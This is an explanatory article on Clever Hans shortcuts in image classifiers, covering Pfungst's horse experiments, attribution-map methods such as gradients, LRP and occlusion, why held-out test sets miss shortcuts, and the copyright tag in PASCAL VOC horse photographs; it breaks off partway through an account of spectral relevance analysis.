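# Clever Hans shortcuts in image classifiers and the attribution maps that exposed them

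## What a Clever Hans shortcut is and how attribution maps work

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns a score for each category it has learned, such as "horse", "ship" or "pneumonia". Developers supply thousands of pictures labelled with the right answers, rather than writing rules for recognising a horse. A training procedure then adjusts the program's internal numbers, called weights, until the scores fit the answers. Nothing in that procedure forces the score for "horse" to depend on the horse. If many of the horse pictures, and hardly any others, have a photographer's name in the corner, a classifier can do well by detecting the name.

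Researchers call such a cue a Clever Hans shortcut. Attribution maps can help reveal one by scoring each pixel or region of an image by how much it contributed to the classifier's output. People usually view the map as a coloured overlay on the image. Saliency maps, relevance maps and heatmaps are all kinds of attribution map. These maps have helped uncover shortcuts in ordinary photographs and medical scans, though experiments have shown that they can mislead.

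### The horse that watched its questioners

In the early 1900s, the schoolteacher Wilhelm von Osten exhibited his horse Hans in Germany, claiming that Hans could add, read, spell and name musical notes. Hans answered by tapping a hoof. In 1904 a commission under the psychologist Carl Stumpf found no trickery, and Stumpf's assistant Oskar Pfungst took over the tests.

In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes first controlling who knew the answer. He showed the horse cards with numerals, and Hans tapped the correct number in 98% of 42 tests when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 tests when nobody present did. To test addition, Pfungst and von Osten each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that neither man knew the sum, and Hans got 3 of 31 right. When the men repeated each problem knowing the sum, he got 29 of 31 right.

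So the answers came from the people, and Pfungst fitted Hans with large blinders to find out which sense the horse used to pick them up. Hans answered correctly in 6% of the 35 tests in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 89% of the 56 in which he could. In an earlier round with smaller blinders, nobody could tell in 39 of 108 tests whether Hans had peered over the edge. Von Osten counted those doubtful tests as tests without sight, which made it look as if the horse needed no visual sign. As far as Pfungst could tell, Hans never looked at the objects he was supposed to count, and he strained to keep the questioner in view.

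Pfungst then found the sign by watching von Osten. After posing a problem, a questioner bent forward a little to watch the hoof, and Hans began to tap. At the right number, the questioner's head jerked slightly upward, and Hans stopped. Pfungst checked this by making the movements on purpose. He told Hans to tap 13 but stayed bent until he had counted 20, and Hans tapped 20. He asked for 3 plus 4 but kept still until 14, and Hans tapped 14. Twenty-six tests of this kind gave the same result.

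Hans's wrong answers under changed conditions raised the suspicion that he was relying on a cue. Tests with blinders and observations of his gaze narrowed the suspicion to something he saw the questioner do. Only tests in which the questioner bent and jerked on purpose established which movement Hans was using. Much of the work on image classifiers repeats these steps or leaves some of them out.

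### From the horse to the classifier

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the horse's name to machine learning models that reach the right answer through an accidental correlation in the data and will probably fail where the correlation is absent. Its best-known example is a classifier that recognised some photographs of horses by a copyright tag.

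The developer of a classifier starts with a collection of labeled images. Most of them form the *training set*, on which the training procedure fits the classifier's weights. The developer keeps the rest as a *held-out test set*, whose images are new to the classifier but come from the same source. An *external test set* comes from another source, such as a hospital that supplied no training images.

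Two scores for test performance recur in the literature, and both depend only on how the classifier ranks the images. Suppose it ranks four pictures by their "horse" score in the order horse, dog, horse, car. To get the *average precision* (AP), we compute, for each horse, the fraction of pictures from the top of the ranking down to that horse that are horses, and then average these fractions. Here they are 1/1 and 2/3, so the AP is 0.83. The *area under the ROC curve* (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen horse ranks above a randomly chosen non-horse. Three of the four such pairs here are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. A perfect score on either measure is 1, or 100%. Random ranking gives an AUC of about 0.5, while its AP depends on how common the horses are.

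A *Clever Hans shortcut* is a cue that a model relies on because it predicts the label in a dataset, even though it has no meaningful link to the task. These three conditions need different kinds of evidence. Examining the dataset is enough to show that a tag goes with the label "horse". Reliance must be checked for each model, because models trained for the same task can differ. Lapuschkin and colleagues compared two classifiers on the same photographs, and only one used the tag. Whether a cue has a meaningful link to the task is a matter of human judgement.

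Attribution maps give evidence about which parts of an image a classifier relies on. A complete explanation of a classifier's output would trace the causal chain from input to score, which Lapuschkin and colleagues concede is not available. A map is a reduced substitute that gives one number for each pixel or region. *Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026; XAI is short for explainable artificial intelligence) sorts the methods for computing these numbers into four families: methods that measure the sensitivity of the score, decompose the score, perturb the image, or fit a simpler model to the classifier's behaviour.

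### Gradients and their variants

The oldest of the common methods asks how much the score would move if a pixel changed slightly. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from a linear classifier, whose score for class $c$ is a weighted sum of the pixels of image $I$:

$$S_c(I) = w_c^T I + b_c$$

In a linear classifier, the size of a pixel's weight measures its importance. A deep network is not linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image $I_0$. The weights of that function are the derivatives of the class score with respect to the pixels, $w = \partial S_c/\partial I$ at $I_0$, and one backward pass computes them all. Simonyan and colleagues then take the absolute value of each derivative and, for colour images, keep the largest of a pixel's three channel values. In the resulting map, a small change to a bright pixel would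 affect the score a lot.

A gradient map shows which pixels would change the score if altered slightly, which is different from showing which pixels produced it. Suppose that a score depends on the visible amount $x$ of a copyright tag, rising from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and staying at 1 for larger $x$. For an image with $x = 3$, a little more or less tag changes nothing, so the gradient is zero and the map is blank, even though the entire score comes from the tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues point out more generally that gradient methods analyse the local variation of the function and, strictly speaking, do not explain the prediction.

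*Integrated gradients* deals with this by averaging gradients along a path. The user picks a baseline image $x'$ that stands for "nothing there", often plain black, and fades it step by step into the real image $x$. The method averages each pixel's gradient over the steps and multiplies it by the pixel's total change:

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

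In the tag example, the gradient is 1 over the first third of the path and 0 afterwards. Its average is 1/3, and multiplying by the total change of 3 gives 1, the full score. In general, the attributions add up to the difference between the image's score and the baseline's score, so they depend on the choice of baseline. A pixel that already has its baseline colour, such as one in a black marking when the baseline is black, gets an attribution of zero even if the classifier relies on it.

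*SmoothGrad* also averages, but it averages the gradient maps of many copies of the image, each with random noise added. This removes much of the speckle from raw gradient maps. It would not fix the tag example unless the noise were large enough to push $x$ below 1. As Anders and colleagues note, users can combine SmoothGrad with other methods for making sensitivity maps.

*Guided backpropagation* changes the backward pass itself. Most image networks contain units called ReLUs, which let positive values through and replace negative ones with zero. An ordinary gradient passes back through a ReLU only if the value that entered it on the way forward was positive. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, had used a different backward procedure, the deconvolutional network, to picture what the intermediate layers respond to. Simonyan and colleagues showed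 that it matches the gradient calculation except at the ReLUs, where it checks the sign of the signal coming back instead of the value that went forward. Guided backpropagation requires both to be positive. For a forward value of 2 or −2 and a returning signal of 3 or −3, the results are these:

| Forward value | Returning signal | Gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
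| 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | −3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| −2 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| −2 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The resulting maps look clean, partly because the method throws away every negative signal on the way down.

*Grad-CAM* traces gradients back only as far as a network's last convolutional layer, not to the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image in successive layers, and the last of these layers produces a set of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where a learned pattern occurs. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each feature map to get that map's weight, then adds the weighted maps and sets negative values to 0. For example, suppose two feature maps have weights 2 and −1. A cell where their values are 3 and 4 gets 2 × 3 − 4 = 2, and a cell where they are 0 and 4 gets −4, which is set to 0. In a common design, an image 224 pixels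 wide is reduced to a 7 by 7 grid, so each cell covers a square 32 pixels wide. A Grad-CAM map can therefore place the evidence in the lower left corner but can hardly separate a small tag from the grass around it.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the score among the pixels, whereas a gradient measures how the score would change. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) set out to write the output $f(x)$ as a sum of pixel relevances $R_d$. A positive relevance counts as evidence that the object is present, and a negative one as evidence against it. The method starts with the output score and passes it backward through the network layer by layer, and the total must stay the same at each layer.

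The basic rule for handing it down is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\, R_j$$

Here $j$ is a neuron that already has its relevance $R_j$, and $i$ is one of the neurons that feed it. $z_{ij}$ is what $i$ contributed to $j$ when the network processed the image, normally the activation of $i$ times the weight of the connection. Each neuron passes its relevance back to its inputs in proportion to what each contributed. If a neuron has relevance 8 and two inputs that contributed 3 and 1, the first input gets 3/4 of the relevance, which is 6, and the second gets 1/4, which is 2. The sum over $j$ adds up what an input gets from all the neurons it feeds. If the first input also supplied half of what went into another neuron with relevance 4, it gets 2 more, for a total of 8. Repeating the step down to the input layer gives every pixel its relevance.

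Because no relevance is lost between the score and the pixels, adding up the relevances of the pixels in a region, such as a corner containing a tag, shows how much of the score that region accounts for. Summing raw gradients does not give a comparable measure.

The basic rule can fail when contributions have opposite signs. If the two inputs above instead contributed 3 and −2.9, the sum would be 0.1, and the rule would assign them relevances of 240 and −232. These still add up to 8 but would make a useless attribution map. The ε-rule adds a small constant to the denominator. With a constant of 0.1, the relevances become 120 and −116, and half of the total is lost. The αβ-rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. With α = 1 and β = 0, it assigns all 8 to the first input and nothing to the second. With α = 2 and β = −1, it assigns them 16 and −8.

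So there is no single LRP map of a decision, because Bach and colleagues define the method by constraints that several solutions may satisfy. They also show that conserving the total is not enough to make a map meaningful. Their counterexample is a rule that preserves the sum but gives every input a relevance score with the same sign as the prediction, so no part of an image can count against the prediction.

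LRP needs a classifier that splits into layers of computation, but the classifier does not have to be a neural network and the layers do not have to be differentiable. *Analyzing Classifiers* (2015) applied it to Fisher vector classifiers, an older design that describes many small patches of the image, summarises the descriptions in one long list of numbers, and scores that list. For the Fisher vector model in their comparison, Lapuschkin and colleagues used the ε-rule at the top and a "flat" rule, which splits relevance equally, for the patch descriptions. A map made this way cannot show which pixels inside a single patch mattered, although overlapping patches can produce a fairly detailed map.

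### Covering parts of the image, and fitting a simpler model

Occlusion needs no backward pass. The user covers one patch of the image, for instance with a grey square, runs the classifier again and records how far the score falls, then repeats this at the next position. Covering a 224-by-224-pixel image with non-overlapping 16-by-16-pixel squares takes 196 runs, and the 196 drops in score form the map. In the example of the tag that saturates, covering the whole tag lowers the score from 1 to 0, so the tag appears on the map. Covering half of it leaves $x$ at 1.5 and the score at 1, so the tag does not appear if the square is too small.

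RISE, a method related to occlusion, hides random parts of the image many times. It then adds up the masks, weighting each by the score the classifier gave the masked image.

*LIME* builds a local surrogate, a simple model that imitates the classifier for images close to the one being explained. For pictures, it usually divides the image into a few dozen segments, makes many copies with a random selection of segments blanked out, and records the classifier's score for each copy. It then fits the surrogate, typically a linear model, to predict the score from which segments are present, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original. Each segment's coefficient is its attribution. Anders and colleagues point out that the surrogate is less accurate for inputs that differ much from the original image.

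### What access each method needs

| Method | What the user must have |
|---|---|
| Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | The weights, to run a backward pass |
| Guided backpropagation | The weights, and the forward value at each ReLU |
| Grad-CAM | The activations of the last convolutional layer, and gradients down to it |
| LRP | The weights and activations of every layer |
| Occlusion, RISE, LIME | The output scores only, for as many altered images as the method calls for |

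Outsiders who can submit images to a model and see its scores, but not its weights, can use only the methods in the bottom row. In principle they could also estimate a gradient by changing one input value slightly at a time, but that would take a separate query for each of the 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 pixel colour image.

The table also helps in judging what kind of discovery a shortcut was. Researchers who found one with LRP or Grad-CAM used calculations that ran through the model's internals, but they did not work out what particular neurons represent. Lapuschkin and colleagues say explicitly that computing such an explanation does not require this. The researcher ends up looking at a picture of the input, and an occlusion map of the same image might well have highlighted the same area without access to the weights.

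### What a map leaves open

An attribution map assigns shares of the classifier's score to locations in the image, but what a share means depends on the method. The gradient map of the saturated tag is blank and its integrated-gradients map is bright, and both are correct because they measure different things. A map's *faithfulness* is how closely it reflects what the output depends on. A map that highlights a cue the model does not rely on is a *false alarm*, and one that gives no sign of a cue the model does rely on is a *miss*.

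Even a faithful map does not identify which property of the region mattered. Relevance on a corner with a tag in it could come from the letters, their contrast with the background, or a pale strip along the edge of the picture. Pfungst had the same difficulty after he knew that Hans was watching the questioner, so he tested the questioner's movements one by one. Raising the head or an arm made Hans stop, while sideways movements and reaching into a pocket full of carrots had no effect. The equivalent for a classifier is an *intervention test*, in which the experimenter adds, removes or moves the suspected cue and measures how the output changes.

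An attribution map also does not show whether a cue is legitimate. Lapuschkin and colleagues observe that connecting horses with a copyright tag is perfectly valid in the world their dataset portrays. People object because they know that horses outside the dataset have no tags. The same classifier recognised ships largely by the water in the lower half of the picture. Whether that cue is illegitimate is less obvious, because ships are usually on water, and the answer depends on the task. A developer who needs to find ships in dry dock would call the water a shortcut, while someone sorting holiday photographs might be content with it.

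## Why a held-out test set does not reveal a shortcut

A held-out test set usually does not reveal a Clever Hans shortcut, because developers tend to make the test set by splitting one collection at random. If a fifth of the horse pictures in the collection carry a copyright tag, about a fifth of the horses in the test set carry it too, so a classifier's reliance on the tag does not lower its test score. A held-out test set does reveal when a classifier has memorised its training pictures, because memorised answers do not help with new ones.

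### Accuracy group by group

Sorting the test images by label and by cue gives four groups here: horses with a tag, horses without one, and other pictures with and without a tag. Accuracy over the whole test set is then

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_g p_g\,a_g$$

where $p_g$ is the share of the test images that belong to group $g$, and $a_g$ is the fraction of that group the classifier gets right. A random split gives each group about the same share of the test set as of the training set. So the shares that made the cue worth learning are also the weights in the score. A larger test set from the same source would measure the sum more precisely, but the weights would stay the same.

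An invented test set has 100 horse images, 20 of which contain a tag. Model A recognizes 80% of the horses, whether or not the image has a tag. Model B recognizes all 20 tagged horses by the tag and 60 of the other 80 by the animal. Both models recognize 80 of the 100 horses, so they get the same score on these images.

| | Tagged horses found (of 20) | Untagged horses found (of 80) | Total | Total if no horse had a tag |
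|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 16 | 64 | 80 | 80 |
| Model B | 20 | 60 | 80 | 75 |

The last column assumes that model B, without the tags, would find the 20 horses at the same 75% rate as the rest.

If a share $q$ of the horses has a tag, model A still finds 80% of the horses, while model B finds $q + 0.75(1-q) = 0.75 + 0.25q$. The two tie only at $q = 0.2$. With tags on 40% of the horses, model B would find 85%, so a developer choosing by test score would choose the model with the shortcut.

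Model B also labels a tagged car as a horse. If the collection has no tagged cars, that group has $p_g = 0$, and even a 100% error rate on it does not lower the test score. The error appears only when the photographer starts selling pictures of cars. Real scores can be nearly as close as the invented ones. The two classifiers in *Analyzing Classifiers* had APs of 80.45% and 81.60% on horses, though only one of them used the tag.

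Developers often hold back another part of the collection, the validation set, to choose between versions of a model. Delzer and Bender (2026) point out in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* that this set often contains the same misleading correlations, so choosing a model this way does not filter out the shortcut either.

In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) produced the effect in real networks with a cue that people can hardly see. They used ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and randomly assigned each class one of 22 JPEG compression settings. In each version of the training set, a fixed percentage of the images got the setting of their class, and the rest got a random one. About 45 classes share each setting, so the compression narrows the choice of class but cannot identify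 it by itself.

The researchers then tested how well the trained network's internal features separated the classes. On test images compressed by the same scheme as the training images, accuracy rose as the link between class and compression grew stronger, so a developer who had only these images would have seen steady improvement. On the original test images, weak links made no noticeable difference, and strong ones lowered accuracy.

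### Why training settles on the cue

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020), Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues group the rules a network could learn by the images they work on. Some rules work on the training images, fewer also work on held-out images, and fewer still work on images that differ systematically from the training set. Geirhos and colleagues define a shortcut as a rule that works on held-out images but fails on the systematically different ones, so the term refers to the whole rule, not just the cue.

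"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In both the training and held-out images, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. The task can be solved by shape, by position, or by counting white pixels, since the moons are smaller. A small, fully connected network learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere. Nothing in the training images indicated that it should use shape instead. A convolutional network would not have taken this shortcut, because its design makes position hard to use.

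Which rule a network learns depends partly on which is easiest to learn. Geirhos and colleagues argue that simple cues have an advantage because the usual measure of training error tends to stop a network from learning more once it has a simple predictor that works, and because the usual optimisation procedures favour simple functions. If a tag in the corner is easier to detect than a horse seen from any angle, a network can learn to classify the tagged pictures by the tag, and those pictures then do little to make it learn what a horse looks like.

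### Equal scores, different models

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure *underspecified* if it can return many models with about the same held-out score. The model a developer gets may depend on something as arbitrary as the random seed, a number which sets both the network's starting weights and the order of the training images.

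"Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning" describes 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image network, trained on ImageNet with only the random seed changed. The networks averaged 75.9% accuracy on the standard test set, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the test images, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's accuracy on the standard test set did not reliably predict its accuracy on the pixelated images.

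Medical models behaved similarly, though the evidence is thinner. Ten eye-disease classifiers, again identical except for their random starting point, varied more in AUC on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test set (p = 0.007). D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten skin-condition classifiers across skin types. The models differed by more than sampling noise would readily explain for only one skin type, and the researchers call that result exploratory.

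The tests with pixelated images and an unfamiliar camera show that models with equal scores can work differently, but they do not identify a cue. An experiment on text comes closer to identifying one. D'Amour and colleagues trained 100 models to rate how similar two sentences are, then measured whether each model matched a profession more readily with "a man" or "a woman". Across the models, the correlation between these preferences and the actual share of women in each profession ranged from about 0.3 to 0.7. So the same training procedure produced some models that relied heavily on gender stereotypes and others that relied on them much less.

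D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from a *structural* failure, in which a model must use the misleading cue to get the best possible held-out score. The invented horses can illustrate both. With tags on 20% of the horses, models A and B tie, and a developer who adds a test for the tag can choose model A without losing held-out accuracy. With tags on 40%, choosing model A means accepting held-out accuracy five percentage points lower, at least until someone trains a better model that ignores tags.

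### Whether larger pretrained models escape the problem

Geirhos and colleagues argued in 2020 that shortcuts would persist at scale because large collections have systematic biases too, even though a classifier trained on billions of pictures has presumably seen many horses without tags. Later evidence mostly supports this for model size, but is more mixed for the size and quality of the training data.

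Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, tested 194 public models that score how well an image fits a written phrase. In one of their benchmarks, UrbanCars, each composite picture shows a city car or a country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. These combinations form eight groups. They report the *worst-group accuracy*, the smallest $a_g$ in the sum above, so high accuracy in one group cannot offset low accuracy in another.

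Larger models tended to do better on ImageNet, with a rank correlation of 0.68 between size and accuracy, but the correlation between size and worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars was 0.05. Two models with nearly identical ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, had worst-group accuracies of 86.4% and 31.2%. When Sarridis and colleagues compared models that differed only in size, worst-group accuracy was 4.2 points lower on average for the larger model, but it rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13. This looks more like a lack of benefit than harm. The largest model had 3.6 billion parameters, so the study does not show what happens at larger sizes.

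The amount of training data correlated with worst-group accuracy (0.41). Models trained on one carefully filtered collection averaged 78.7%, against 54.1% for an unfiltered collection of similar size, though these averages pool whatever models happened to use each collection. But more data does not always mean weaker misleading links. Stojnić and colleagues found a slightly stronger association between class and JPEG settings in the 21,000-class version of ImageNet than in the 1,000-class version, and models trained on the larger version were more sensitive to traces of those settings. In LAION, a collection of captioned web images, pictures with captions about football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land.

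Misleading cues also cause errors in chatbots that accept images. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started with picture questions that OpenAI's GPT-4o had answered wrongly. GPT-4o and then human annotators picked out the errors that a cue could explain, such as an umbrella suggesting rain in a sunny scene. For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the cue and ten without. Yang and colleagues kept 124 cues for which at least one of three models scored at least 30 points higher without the cue.

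Fifteen models from spring 2025 or earlier scored between 23% and 51% on the generated pictures with a cue, where guessing would give 41%. They scored between 64% and 85% on ordinary questions from the same benchmarks. Yang and colleagues selected cues that had already fooled a model, so these figures show that such failures exist across many models, but not how common they are.

In pathology, developers pretrain large networks on microscope images of tissue and reuse them for many diagnostic tasks. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) found that the internal features of all ten networks it examined strongly reflected which medical centre an image came from. According to *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025), *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology* (Kömen, de Jong and colleagues, 2025) extended the comparison to 20 models and found that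 none was fully robust.

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) stresses that finding information about the hospital in a network's features does not prove that a diagnosis relies on it. The ten-model study also found some evidence of reliance. It traced errors in cancer type by classifiers built on these features to similarities with images of other classes from the same centre.

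### Tests that can catch a shortcut

D'Amour and colleagues describe three ways to test behaviour that a held-out score leaves open. Applied to the invented model B, they would work like this:

| Test | What the developer needs | Result for model B |
|---|---|---|
| External images | Labelled images from a source where tags do not go with horses | Finds 75% of horses instead of 80% |
| Accuracy by group | A record of which test images have a tag | Finds 100% of tagged horses, 75% of untagged ones |
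| Edited pairs | A suspected cue, and a way to add or remove it cleanly | Labels a car as a horse once it has a tag |

Testing on external images is the only option in the table that does not require the developer to name the cue. Researchers noticed this way that some chest X-ray classifiers did worse at new hospitals. But the test works only if the link between cue and label changes between sources. If the new source buys its horse pictures from the same photographer, model B passes. According to *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, many popular benchmarks have this flaw, because the harmful correlations do not shift between their training and test images.

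Even when the link changes for some images, a combined score can hide the change. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched for subsets of the external images on which models with higher held-out accuracy did worse, and found some that included more than half of the images. A drop in the external score is also hard to interpret. With only 100 horse pictures, sampling noise alone could explain a fall from 80% to 75%, and a clear drop could come from a different camera or harder pictures rather than a missing cue.

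Measuring accuracy by group requires no new images, but someone has to choose a cue and label the images for it. Delzer and Bender note that such labels are rarely available and that the informative groups are often tiny. In the example, the test set contains no tagged cars, so sorting it cannot expose the model's error on them. A gap in accuracy between groups also does not prove that the model relies on the cue. If the photographer who tags his pictures also takes clearer ones, a model that ignores the tag would still recognize his horses more often.

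Edited pairs remove that doubt by keeping the rest of the picture the same. They can also fill the empty group if the developer pastes the tag onto a hundred cars and counts how many the classifier then labels as horses. This intervention test gives the most direct evidence of reliance on the tag, but it requires a clean edit, since painting over a tag may leave a smudge that itself affects the score. The pictures in Yang and colleagues' benchmark are a looser version, because the generator drew the scenes with and without the cue separately, and they may differ in other ways.

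Sorting test images by a feature, or editing that feature into them, requires the developer to suspect the feature first. A developer who has never thought about copyright tags will not label images by whether they have one or paste one onto pictures of cars. The developer can get the idea from an attribution map if it highlights the corner where the tag is.

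## The copyright tag in the PASCAL VOC horse photographs

PASCAL VOC 2007 is a collection of 9,963 photographs with labels for 20 kinds of object, including horses, boats and aeroplanes. Researchers compared classifiers on it for years without noticing that many of the horse photographs carry a copyright tag. *Analyzing Classifiers* revealed the tag in 2015 by comparing the attribution maps of two classifiers on these pictures.

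Averaged over the 20 classes, the deep network had an AP of 72.12%, against 59.99% for the Fisher vector classifier. On horses the two nearly tied, with 81.60% for the deep network and 80.45% for the Fisher vector classifier. From these scores alone, a reader might have concluded that the Fisher vector classifier, the older design, happened to be good at recognizing horses.

### How the Fisher vector classifier works

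The Fisher vector classifier shrinks a picture to at most 480 pixels on its longer side and converts it to greyscale. It then describes small overlapping patches, about 69,000 in an average picture, by the directions of the edges in them. It compares these patches with 256 typical kinds of patch, which the researchers had fitted to the training pictures, and records how far the patches differ from each kind on average and how much they vary. These records form the Fisher vector, a list of about 41,000 numbers that no longer shows where in the picture a patch came from.

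To keep some of that information, the classifier makes one list for the whole picture, one for each of three strips and one for each quarter. Each of the 20 classes has its own linear formula, which multiplies each of the roughly 330,000 numbers in these lists by a learned weight and adds up the results. The formula produces a yes or no for its class regardless of the results for the other classes. Because the lower left quarter has its own list, the formula for "horse" can give a high weight to lettering there and a low weight to lettering elsewhere.

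*Analyzing Classifiers* adapted LRP to this design in three steps. The first step divides the score among the $D$ entries of the list. Entry $d$ gets its weight $w_d$ times its value $\phi_d$, plus an equal share of the formula's constant term $b$:

$$R_d = w_d\,\phi_d + \frac{b}{D}$$

The second step distributes each entry's relevance among the patches in proportion to their contributions to that entry. These contributions can nearly cancel, so the researchers used the ε-rule with a constant of 100, which produced better maps than the other variants they tried.

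The third step is the flat rule, which spreads each patch's relevance evenly over its pixels. Since the patches are 16 to 40 pixels wide, the maps are coarse.

The researchers also checked whether the maps reflected what the score depends on. They replaced up to 10,000 patches per picture with randomly generated ones, 100 at a time, and tracked the score. It fell faster when they replaced the most relevant patches first than when they replaced patches in random order. They ran this test five times on each of 5,774 correct detections. It is a weak test, but a map unrelated to the score would have failed it.

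### The tag in the corner

In one horse photograph, the Fisher vector map placed almost all the relevance in the bottom left corner, while the deep network's map highlighted the horse. The corner contained a copyright tag, and a search of the collection found similar tags at the bottom or bottom left of about 20% of the horse pictures. No drop in accuracy or odd mistake had drawn attention to the tag before the map did.

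The researchers then averaged the maps of a random sample of horse pictures, and the bottom left corner stood out again, so the first photograph was not an exception. Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest that people who checked the pictures over the years were looking for objects and paid no attention to the text.

Lapuschkin and colleagues edited pictures to confirm that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag. After they removed the tag from a horse photograph, the classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the deep network's score hardly changed. In the Fisher vector map of the edited photograph, the relevance in the corner was gone and the rest looked as before. They also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier correctly found no horse in it, but detected one after they added the tag.

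Adding the tag to the car picture is the more informative edit, because a retouching smudge alone is unlikely to make the classifier detect a horse there. Lapuschkin and colleagues describe the result as a change from "car" to "horse". But each class has its own formula, so the edit shows only that the horse formula's output changed from no to yes, and the car formula's output may have been yes both times.

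The edits show the effect on a few pictures. Across the whole test set, Lapuschkin and colleagues compared each classifier's *recall*, the fraction of horse pictures in which it found the horse, on pictures with and without a tag. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on tagged pictures, and the deep network's was largely the same on both. The researchers did not recompute the AP after removing the tags from every picture, which would have shown how much of the 80.45% depended on the tags.

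Sorting pictures in this way can also mislead. Both classifiers had higher recall on pictures with wooden show-jumping hurdles, but the maps suggest that only the Fisher vector classifier relied on the hurdles. Its relevance lay on them, while the deep network's lay on the horse and the rider's knees. Pictures with hurdles often show a horse from the front in mid-jump, and the network did very well on horses with that tall, slim outline, so its higher recall probably came from the pose. This interpretation rests on the maps, without the kind of edited pictures that supported the finding about the tag.

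### Boats and the water under them

Horses were not the only class that the Fisher vector classifier recognised by something else in the picture. To compare classes, *Analyzing Classifiers* introduced the *outside-inside relevance ratio*, which uses the boxes that come with PASCAL VOC and mark where each object is:

$$\mu = \frac{\text{average positive relevance per pixel outside the boxes}}{\text{average positive relevance per pixel inside the boxes}}$$

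Suppose the box around a horse covers 10,000 pixels and contains 6 units of relevance, while the remaining 40,000 pixels contain 4 units. The ratio of relevance per pixel outside the box to relevance per pixel inside it is then (4/40,000) / (6/10,000), or about 0.17. A high ratio means that the classifier relies heavily on the surroundings.

The ratio would be the same if all 4 units lay on a small tag, because the average includes the empty background. The ratio is therefore better at detecting reliance on water or sky than on a small tag. Lapuschkin and colleagues later averaged only over pixels with positive relevance, which helps unless the background has a little relevance everywhere. The boxes are also imperfect, since a box around an aeroplane taking off at an angle contains a lot of sky.

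The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the deep network, and its ratios were particularly high for boats and aeroplanes. It also used the surroundings to classify chairs, dining tables, potted plants and sofas, which often appear in the same rooms. Its ratios were low for bicycles, cars and motorbikes, perhaps because a street scene does not help tell them apart.

In the boat pictures, the relevance lay on the water. Boats below the horizon often received negative relevance because they covered some of the water. A person sitting in front of the water also received negative relevance, even though people appear in almost a third of the boat pictures. Lapuschkin and colleagues then tried a photograph of a shipwreck on land. The Fisher vector classifier treated it as strong evidence against a boat and predicted an aeroplane, while the outline of the wreck still counted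 as evidence for a boat in the deep network. The error fits the maps, though one photograph cannot show how often it would happen.

| Class | AP, Fisher vector | AP, deep network | What the Fisher vector maps highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% | The tag, hurdles, horse and rider |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% | Water in the lower part of the picture |
| Aeroplane | 79.08% | 88.08% | The aeroplane, and sky in the upper part |
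| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% | Wool, and the grass around the sheep |

A developer who looked for faults by comparing APs would have started with classes like sheep, where the gap is 24 points, and checked horses near the end. The sheep maps showed that the Fisher vector classifier responded to the texture of the wool and ignored the animal's shape. Wool lies inside the bounding box, so the ratio for sheep was low. A low ratio therefore does not mean a classifier recognises the whole object.

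### Sorting the maps of a whole dataset

The researchers found the tag by looking at maps one at a time, which is slow for thousands of pictures. In 2019, Lapuschkin and colleagues proposed *spectral relevance analysis* (SpRAy), which groups the maps first so a person only has to look at a few examples from each group.

SpRAy starts by computing an LRP map for every picture of a class. It lays a grid over each map, typically 20 by 20 cells, and adds up the relevance in each cell, which gives all the maps the same size. It then links each map to the few others that resemble it most. The links form a matrix $W$, in which $w_{ij}$ is 1 if maps $i$ and $j$ are linked and 0 if they are not. A diagonal matrix $D$ holds the number of links of each map, and their difference is the *graph Laplacian*:

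$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues of $L$ that equal zero is the number of groups with no links between them. For example, suppose maps 1 and 2 have their relevance in a corner, and maps 3 and 4 have it in the centre. The only links are between 1 and 2 and between 3 and 4, so

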